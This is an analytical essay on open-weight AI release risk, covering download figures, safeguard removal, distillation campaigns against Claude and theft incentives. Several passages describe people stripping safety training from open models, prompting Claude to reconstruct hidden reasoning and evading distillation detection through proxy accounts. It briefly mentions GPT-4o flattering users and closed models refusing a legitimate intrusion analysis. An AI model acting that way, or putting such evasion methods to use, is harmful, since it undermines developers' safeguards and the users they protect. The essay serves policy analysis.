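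The Qwen figures come from TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, and the other download figures come from Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Constellation Research quotes the number of Google derivatives. The number of Meta derivatives is calculated from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many.

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives for Qwen. The download figure includes sites other than Hugging Face, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Hugging Face's own count of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with its earlier estimate of 180 to 210 new ones a day.

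Most derivatives are small modifications. In a slightly older dataset, *hf derivatives monthly*, 70 percent of Qwen's derivatives are adapters, which are small files of changes loaded on top of the original weights. Another 21 percent are fully retrained versions, and 7 percent, or 9,564, are compressed ones. The AI Wire reports a much higher figure, 28,531, for Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. The two sources evidently classify files differently, so neither count is exact. Qwen's own team published only 54 of the GGUF conversions, and outsiders published the rest.

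Download counts are harder to interpret. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a "download" is a request to Hugging Face's servers for a file, and some requests only check a file's details without fetching it. The counts also include repeat downloads by the same user, and a company's servers may fetch the same model every time they restart.

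Stricter download counts are far lower. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found 1.7 billion unique downloads of all models in Hugging Face's history. The site's ordinary count shows 1.55 billion downloads of one small text-search model in seven months of 2026.

That model also shows why a family's download total is weak evidence about frontier models. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion account for 1 percent. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. The 2 billion Qwen downloads are therefore mostly evidence of demand for small, cheap models, which few people would want to withhold.

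Download counts also leave out private copies, downloads from other sites, and use through a hosting company, which may serve a million people from one download. A count for the developer's own page leaves out copies that other people have posted, which can be more popular than the original. A coding model called Ornith had 1.14 million downloads from its main page in the four weeks to mid-July, and another 1.79 million from its GGUF page.

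The exact number of holders hardly matters for a release decision. Many downloads of GLM-5.2 in its first month were probably incomplete, because Hugging Face would have sent out about 770 petabytes if every one had fetched all 1.5 TB. But even if only one in 100 produced a separate full copy, there would be more than 5,000 holders, whereas a state that steals a model might share it with five.

### Models that improve after release

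What people can do with a developer's published files changes over time, even though the files stay the same. In early 2025, researchers published a method called s1 for teaching an existing model to reason at length before answering. They retrained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had released in September 2024, on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Its score on a demanding American mathematics exam rose from 27 to 57 percent.

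The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at the rental price of $2.95 per chip per hour quoted earlier. That excludes the researchers' time and the cost of finding the right 1,000 problems, but the researchers also published the problems, so nobody else had to pay for either. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had used its R1 reasoning model to retrain several older Qwen and Llama models in a similar way and given away the retrained models.

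When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, tests couldn't have measured what these methods would later add to the model, because the methods weren't public yet. A developer can try to anticipate some of what later methods will add. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI retrained its open model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and tested the result before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available.

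This is much better than testing only the version the developer plans to publish. But OpenAI could try only the methods it knew about, and publication is permanent. A developer should therefore leave a margin between what its model can do in the best test it can devise and the level it considers too dangerous to publish. The s1 result suggests that the margin needs to be large, at least for abilities like mathematics where longer reasoning helps a lot.

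Stolen models can improve too, because anyone who has the weights can apply published methods to them. A state with good engineers would therefore gain much of the same benefit, but it wouldn't get the work that outsiders do on a particular model once it is public, such as finding which settings break it or which training examples help most.

### What people built on LLaMA

The LLaMA leak of March 2023 offers a way to separate the effects of public weights from the effects of a licence, because a torrent made the weights available to everyone even though Meta hadn't given everyone permission to use them.

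People started building on LLaMA anyway. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran a compressed LLaMA on a MacBook. Two days later, somebody ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. At the end of the month, another academic group announced Vicuna, which was better at conversation and cost about $300 to train.

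The amplification that follows a release requires public weights and enough interested people, but not a licence. If a thief posted a frontier model online, hobbyists would probably start compressing and retraining it within days.

The missing licence did slow businesses down. The Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to find the original themselves. Other groups spent months and a lot of computing power training replacements that companies could legally use. Big cloud companies started offering Llama models only after Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 with a licence that covered most commercial use. That was four and a half months after the leak, whereas GLM-5.2 had no equivalent wait.

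LLaMA is an imperfect test case. Meta had published the code for running the model and was sending the weights to approved academics, so Stanford's researchers might have built Alpaca without the leak. A thief who posted a closed model might not have the code to run it. LLaMA was also small enough for hobbyists to run at home, so fewer people could do the early work on a leaked model of K3's size.

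Some of the tools people built for LLaMA have outlasted it. Gerganov's llama.cpp now runs models of up to about 2.8 trillion parameters. In May 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, counted 176,000 public models in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. About 9,200 new ones appeared each month in March and April, nearly double the rate of the previous five months. If another model leaked, people could use all these tools with it from the first day.

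### Who can remove the safeguards

A thief can remove a model's safeguards, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. Public release lets more people do this, and do it more easily.

Once a model is public, one person can remove its safeguards and everyone else can download the result, which takes no more skill than downloading an ordinary model. Thieves who keep a stolen model private have to remove the safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

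Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which retraining a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. If even a small share of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives have this problem, thousands of models are affected, and their makers may not know.

The number of unrestricted models is a poor measure of harm, because many people want them for fiction, security work or just to avoid pointless refusals. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An image model that a thief kept private could not have become so widely used.

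A developer that plans to publish a model can try to make it less dangerous first. Casper and colleagues describe research in which filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made a model know much less about it. The filtering took under 1 percent of the training computation, and it withstood retraining better than teaching the model to refuse did. But filtering has failed in other cases, and nobody knows how well it works for skills like hacking, which overlap heavily with useful ones. If it works for the danger in question, a planned release could be safer than the leak of an unfiltered model.

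### The same tools for researchers and defenders

The same features that make an open model easier to misuse also make it easier to use well. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier, including by examining its internal workings. An API doesn't normally allow researchers to do that. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an open model years later, because the developer can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. This protected users, but researchers could no longer study the faulty version through the API.

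Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones, without any signal. The benefit is clear, but the model is small enough to run on a phone, so the example isn't evidence for publishing a frontier model. Özcan and colleagues rely partly on research about open-source software, and acknowledge that studies of the economic benefits of advanced open models are limited. Both sides of the argument tend to use evidence from smaller or older technology.

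The best evidence that a large open model can help defenders is still the investigation of the intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders had left a log of more than 17,000 events. After closed models refused to help analyse it, Hugging Face's staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. With a closed model, it would have had to send them even if the model had not refused the request, unless the developer was willing to install the model on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

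The case depended on most of the steps that follow a release. GLM-5.2 was only four weeks old, but compressed versions and serving software already existed, and the licence let companies use it without asking permission. If a spy agency had stolen an equally good closed model, Hugging Face would have gained nothing.

But this one case doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests the balance in hacking may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang attributes this partly to defenders not yet being able to fully trust AI tools on critical systems.

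It's also unclear how capable a model defenders need. One reader asked Hugging Face whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would have been good enough, since most small organisations that get hacked can't run anything as large as GLM-5.2. If the smaller model would have been enough, a developer could withhold its most capable model without hurting defenders much. If not, small organisations would need either a cheap host that accepts this kind of work or a much better small model.

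## Accounting for distillation through paid access

The developer of a closed model sells access to it without releasing the weights, and a rival can collect enough of the model's answers to train a similar one. The term q<sub>distillation</sub> in the formula for added access covers this route. Distillation requires no break-in, but the rival needs a model to start from, many chips and people who know how to train models, so only a few companies and states can distil a frontier model themselves. Everyone else has to wait for one of them to publish the result. Several of the Chinese companies that American officials accuse of distillation publish their models.

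### Training on another model's answers

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher model gives to each possible next token. Customers can't do this with most closed models, because the APIs don't reveal enough of these probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on text that a stronger model wrote.

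The rival starts by collecting prompts. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a typical dataset for this kind of training has about a million of them, and finding good ones is often the hardest part. The prompts have to cover the skill the rival wants and be difficult enough to be worth learning from.

Next, the rival sends the prompts to the stronger model and records the responses. It wants the model's reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning shows the student how to reach those answers. Developers of closed models often hide this reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude originally used, but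 it can still be good training material.

The rival then throws out bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the rival's model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a high score. The stronger model can write the tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards. Lambert doubts this achieved much, because DeepSeek collected so few samples that it was probably running a small experiment.

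### What the student learns

Training on reasoning text can greatly improve a weak model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a Llama model with three billion parameters initially solved fewer than 1 percent of the grade-school word problems in a standard test. Training it on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3 percent, while training it on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised its score to between 52 and 55 percent.

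The same method helped much less on harder problems. On a test of competition mathematics, training on questions and answers alone raised the student model's score from 1 percent to 11 percent, and including the reasoning raised it to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text but still helped, so a developer that shows customers only summaries still gives them useful training data.

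Larger student models gain more from distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA) to compare DeepSeek's R1 with the Qwen models trained on its outputs.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
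| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's performance on MATH, but it lost more than half on the other tests, so MATH alone overstates how much of R1's ability it kept. Epoch AI also finds that small distilled models are often poor at recalling facts, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities.

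The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites research in which small models learned poorly from the reasoning of much stronger ones. Lambert says that teams building fully open models have had great difficulty switching to the most capable teachers, and often get the best results from a smaller, unexpected one.

The student model is not a copy of the teacher, however good it becomes. It starts with its own weights, and training adjusts them until its answers resemble the teacher's. A vast number of weight settings would give similar answers to a million prompts but different answers to other prompts, so no one can tell from the collected answers which weights the teacher has. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of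 the original".

Dangerous abilities matter most to a release decision, and they may transfer less well than others. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, a rival who asks gets only refusals to train on. But refusals protect hacking skills less well, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A distilled model also won't have the original's safeguards unless the rival trains it to refuse, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

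### What the Americans allege

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

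Anthropic says it traced the requests through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

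The government then adopted the accusation in Kratsios' memorandum of 23 April, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) identifies as NSTM-4. Kratsios told federal agencies that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Anthropic told senators in a letter that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

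The most detailed official account is advisory AA26-251A, which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their allegation that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies list the American models that each company targeted, including 18 for Moonshot. They also say that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not say that Beijing ordered them.

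One of the advisory's best-known claims is that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. This claim is weaker than it looks. Most of the models that SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Their answers could have improved later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not V3 or R1, which made the company famous. For those two, DeepSeek may have relied on older GPT-4 models, some of which are on the list.

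### What the Chinese reply

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three accused by Anthropic had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. None of the six named in the September advisory replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Chinese officials have responded more openly. The embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reported, and in September it called the advisory an attack on China's AI development. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest answer on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusations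 "lack any actual evidence" and reflected a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been distilled from them, and that some already lead the world.

The timing argument is somewhat persuasive against claims about a particular recent teacher, because training a model takes months. It is much weaker against the general accusation, because a company can fine-tune an existing model quickly and MiniMax allegedly changed teachers in a day. The double-standard argument is partly right on the facts. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot gives Kimi's weights away, so Thinking Machines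 didn't need fake accounts, and the ministry didn't mention the fake accounts in its answer.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The accusations are more credible because several American companies and three agencies agree on them, though the agencies may have got much of their information from the companies. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert considers a by-product of training on Claude's text. That alone would be weak evidence, since plenty of Claude's text is on the public internet. Together, the evidence makes large-scale distillation very likely, but how much it helped is a separate question.

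### Sixteen million exchanges in tokens

Lambert assumes that an exchange contained between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. For all three companies in Anthropic's February account:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

Lambert's team built a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens for its own model, Olmo 3. The exchanges would therefore be 8 to 20 times as large as a substantial post-training dataset, and 40 to 100 times as large as the roughly four billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are enough to distil R1. But they would be at most 3 percent of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1, so they couldn't have replaced general training.

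| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion |

These totals depend heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February total would be 16 billion tokens, slightly less than the Olmo 3 dataset. The higher figures are plausible for programming tasks, which run long, but programming tools typically resend the whole conversation with every request, so a simple total may count the same text many times. A careful rival would also discard much of what it collected. Epoch AI's guess for MiniMax is 100 billion tokens, a little below the range in the table.

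Lambert is probably right that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. DeepSeek spread its requests over reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions, and grades are usually short. His claim still looks a bit too confident, because the table's high estimate for these exchanges is close to the four billion tokens that can distil R1. The exchanges may also be only part of what DeepSeek collected.

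Cost isn't much of an obstacle to distillation through paid access. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 160 to 400 billion tokens would cost $8 million to $20 million, and resellers charge much less than the official price. By comparison, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 alone.

### How much distillation explains

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that distillation can't give China abilities equal to America's but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier". Anthropic had argued in February that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people who credit that progress to Chinese ingenuity wrongly conclude that export controls on chips have failed.

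Researchers who train models tend to think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls its effect oversold. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and says that text from a stronger model mainly gives the student model a starting point. The big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At this stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. The hard parts are building varied tasks and graders that the student can't cheat, and a company has to do that work itself.

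Beren's best evidence is R1. DeepSeek trained one version of it by reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples of reasoning. The process was less efficient and the result slightly odd, but it worked. Lambert agrees that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He concludes that distillation matters less than it used to, and he expects that trend to continue. He still thinks distillation can help a lot when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems.

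The thousands of fake accounts that companies have run to distill Claude show that distillation saves money and time, but not that the companies would be stuck without it. According to Beren, Chinese companies could hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as American companies do at a cost of billions of dollars, but buying answers from Claude is cheaper and quicker. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for big ones with plenty of data.

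Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing, but it calls the evidence patchy. The saving varies widely by test; for Qwen models distilled from R1, it was severalfold in science but a hundredfold or more in mathematics. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one, which would still leave the rival behind. It would not help a company with no computing of its own.

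On this evidence, Amodei and his critics could both be right. He describes where Chinese companies stand with distillation, while Beren and Lambert mostly dispute how far they would fall back without it. Amodei gives no figure for that. I find the critics' account of how training works more persuasive than the agencies' claim that distillation is at its core. But even a modest saving could speed up a company that is short of chips by some months.

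### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its API, and promised the weights by 27 July. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5, for programming the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On Moonshot's own benchmarks, however, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Moonshot also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

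Six days after the launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). If it did, some of the apparent effect of distillation came from good chips.

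Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3, but the dates leave some room for doubt. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) mentions restrictions on Fable 5 from 12 June, so the model was out at least five weeks before K3's launch. That is too short for training K3 from scratch but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have collected Fable's answers and found that they made little difference, in which case Kratsios would be right about what Moonshot did and Lambert would be right about the effect on K3. Older Claude models had much more time to influence K3, and in February Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling them.

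Moonshot has since published K3's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets whatever Claude's answers contributed to K3, without a Claude account and without anyone having stolen Claude's weights.

Distilled abilities can also pass from one model to the next. If Moonshot's earlier models learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what they learned may have reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from, and that strong ones make it unnecessary to use Claude or GPT as a teacher. Blocking access to the original teacher would do little to stop this further spread.

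For most groups, q<sub>distillation</sub> is therefore the chance that some company distils the model well enough and publishes the student in time. A criminal gang has almost no chance of training its own imitation of Claude, but it can download K3 as easily as anyone else. Since K3 is both an alleged student of Claude and a rival open model, an analyst should count it under either q<sub>distillation</sub> or q<sub>rival</sub>, but not both.

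### How far open models lag

The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It includes the effects of distillation, independent research and any other causes, so a developer can use it without knowing how much each contributed.

Estimates of the current lag are rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on an index combining many benchmarks and described the lag as "constant-ish", even though the gap in training computation had grown. Amodei's "few months" in July refers to all Chinese models, open or not, and he didn't explain how he got it. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) gave the same figure that month, also without a calculation. In May, Brapodd's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* (2026) presented six to nine months as the figure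 in dispute.

K3 provides a partial check on the length of the lag. It still trailed Fable 5 on most tests at least five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so the lag on those tests was longer than five weeks. But it had already caught up in website programming, so a developer needs to consider the lag for the particular ability it is worried about. General benchmarks can also make the lag look too short, because a company can train its model specifically to do well on them, as some critics accused Moonshot of doing.

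The starting date also matters, because closed developers often use a model internally, or offer it to a few customers, before they release it. Counting from the public release leaves out that time.

Forecasts differ. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and American companies are building enormous data centres. The gap could widen if those companies use their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, has said that it may already be widening. Lambert is more open to surprises. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because it had learned from Opus, so a student model can overtake its teacher if it is released at the right time.

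The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing their model weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed releases and that Meta has alternated between open and closed ones. If the best Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-model lag could grow from months to years while Chinese models kept improving.

To use these figures in the formula, suppose an analyst considers every lag from three to nine months equally likely. The chance that an open model matches a new closed one within six months is:

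(6 − 3) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5, or 50 percent

The chance that someone publishes an open model matching a closed one is close to zero within three months and close to 100 percent within nine. The nine-month figure is too high because nobody has to publish a matching model, and a more cautious estimate might be 80 or 90 percent. Even 80 percent is far higher than the 4 percent a year estimated earlier for a public leak. If a closed model isn't released, most groups are most likely to get its abilities by waiting for someone else's open model.

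### Making distillation harder

A developer can look for accounts that behave like distillers. A single request for help with data analysis looks ordinary, but Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill. The September advisory lists other signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. Because distillers spread their requests over several providers, the agencies also want AI companies to share what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already set up a way to coordinate, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

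Detection is hard because distillers are rare among honest customers. Suppose a service has ten million accounts and distillers control 25,000 of them, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. About four in five flagged accounts would be honest. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 honest accounts, that share would fall to about three in ten. The figures other than the 25,000 are invented, but the example shows why a developer should hesitate to punish an account because of one automated flag.

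This matters because the agencies recommend giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, with shallower reasoning or a different style, without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against a real distiller, who would otherwise switch accounts, but an honest business under suspicion would not know why its results had got worse and would have no reason to complain. The agencies want AI companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes. That would help only if the AI company could recognise those researchers and evaluators, and a business running a large benchmark can look much like a distiller.

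Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer. Lambert thinks Google hid Gemini's reasoning out of fear of distillation, and notes that some prominent early research had relied on that reasoning when it was visible. Customers also lose a way to see where an answer went wrong. Attempts to hide reasoning can also fail. Townsend (2026) reported in October, in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move hidden reasoning between models.

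Another defence leaves a model's reasoning visible but makes it less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), researchers had a model write good reasoning and then rewrite it to hinder student models. Two student models trained on the rewritten text did worse than they would have with the original. Telling the model to write unhelpful reasoning from the start barely worked, leaving the student's accuracy within 3 percent of normal. Rewriting takes extra computing, and honest customers would get the same altered reasoning.

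Stricter identity checks burden a narrower group of users. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that distillers exploited most, so students, researchers and new companies must now provide more proof to get access.

The most effective defence against distillation is for a developer to sell less access to its model. It could offer the model only inside its own products, or only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up its API, because too many customers depend on it and competitors would take the business.

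Governments can try to deter the companies instead. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that in April a House committee advanced a bill that would list foreign companies responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions against them. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese labs. Lambert expects restrictions on chips to achieve much more than restrictions on distillation, because a company can hide behind thousands of accounts more easily than it can smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

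## Judging how open release changes the incentive to spy

A spy who can download a free model nearly as good as a closed one has less reason to steal the closed one. Open release might therefore lower q<sub>theft</sub>, and an analyst who treats the chance of theft as fixed would miss this effect. But open release also affects how fast companies move, how carefully they guard their models and which other secrets are worth stealing, and some of these effects make spying more attractive.

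### What a thief gains

A stolen model puts the thief ahead only until a free model matches it. In the simplest version of the argument:

months of advantage = open-model lag − months the theft takes

If open models catch up with a closed model 12 months after its release, and a thief has it four months after release, the thief gains eight months. If the lag is six months, the thief gains only two, so halving the lag removes three quarters of the benefit. With a lag of four months or less, the thief would do better to wait. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years.

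Two months of advantage justify a theft only if they are worth more than it costs. Suppose the theft costs $10 million, the most that RAND allows for a standard state operation, and each month of advantage is worth $2 million to the thief, a figure invented for this example. Eight months would be worth $16 million and justify the theft, but two months would be worth only $4 million.

Another way to value stolen weights is by the training cost they save. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match after one year and $6 million after two. So old weights lose most of their value even if nobody publishes an equivalent. The thief would also have to pay to run the model, which could cost far more than training if the model's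 ability came from long reasoning.

The four months in the first example are for a thief who starts from scratch. A state that already has an insider or a way into the network might need only two weeks. It would gain 11.5 months with a 12-month lag and 5.5 months with a six-month lag, so halving the lag would remove only about half the benefit. Good open models therefore do less to discourage the states that have prepared best.

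Nobody needs to steal a published model because every would-be thief can download it, so a developer can't count the end of spying on its own model as a benefit of publishing it. The benefit is that other companies' slightly better models become less worth stealing. Even then, a group that gives up on theft because it can download an equivalent still has the capability. In the formula for added access, q<sub>theft</sub> has fallen because q<sub>rival</sub> has risen.

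### Models that are still worth stealing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models are attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states because they are more capable on average. The most attractive are probably those that a company uses internally before releasing them. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months, and an open model matches it six months after its release. A thief who can reach the model from the start of internal use has ten months before a free equivalent arrives. If the theft takes four months, the thief has the model six months before the free equivalent, compared with two months if the theft could begin only at release.

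| Situation | Months until a free equivalent | Months the theft takes | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models are a year behind | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Open models are six months behind | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Open models are six months behind, but the thief already has a way in | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Open models are six months behind, but the thief targets a model four months before its release | 10 | 4 | 6 |
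| Open models are three months behind | 3 | 4 | None |

Even a small lead can be valuable if the model speeds up AI research. With the fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagines, a thief could do ten months' worth of research during a two-month lead, if it had the chips for the experiments. It could then use the results to build a better model, and would keep some of the advantage after free models caught up with the stolen one. Dean expects such leads to compound, and gives this as a reason for American companies to tighten security in 2026.

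So the gap argument is strongest for an ordinary commercial model that has been on sale for some time, and weakest for the models a company most wants to protect.

### Whether a second theft would pay

A state with a good AI laboratory compares a stolen model with its own next model as well as with free ones. This is partly why China steals only one model, Agent-2, in the AI 2027 scenario. When a reader called it naive to expect only one or two thefts by China, one of the scenario's contributors replied that after the first theft, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another one harder and slower. The contributor added that because China would be only two or three months behind through 2027, a second theft would gain it too little to be worth the extra effort.

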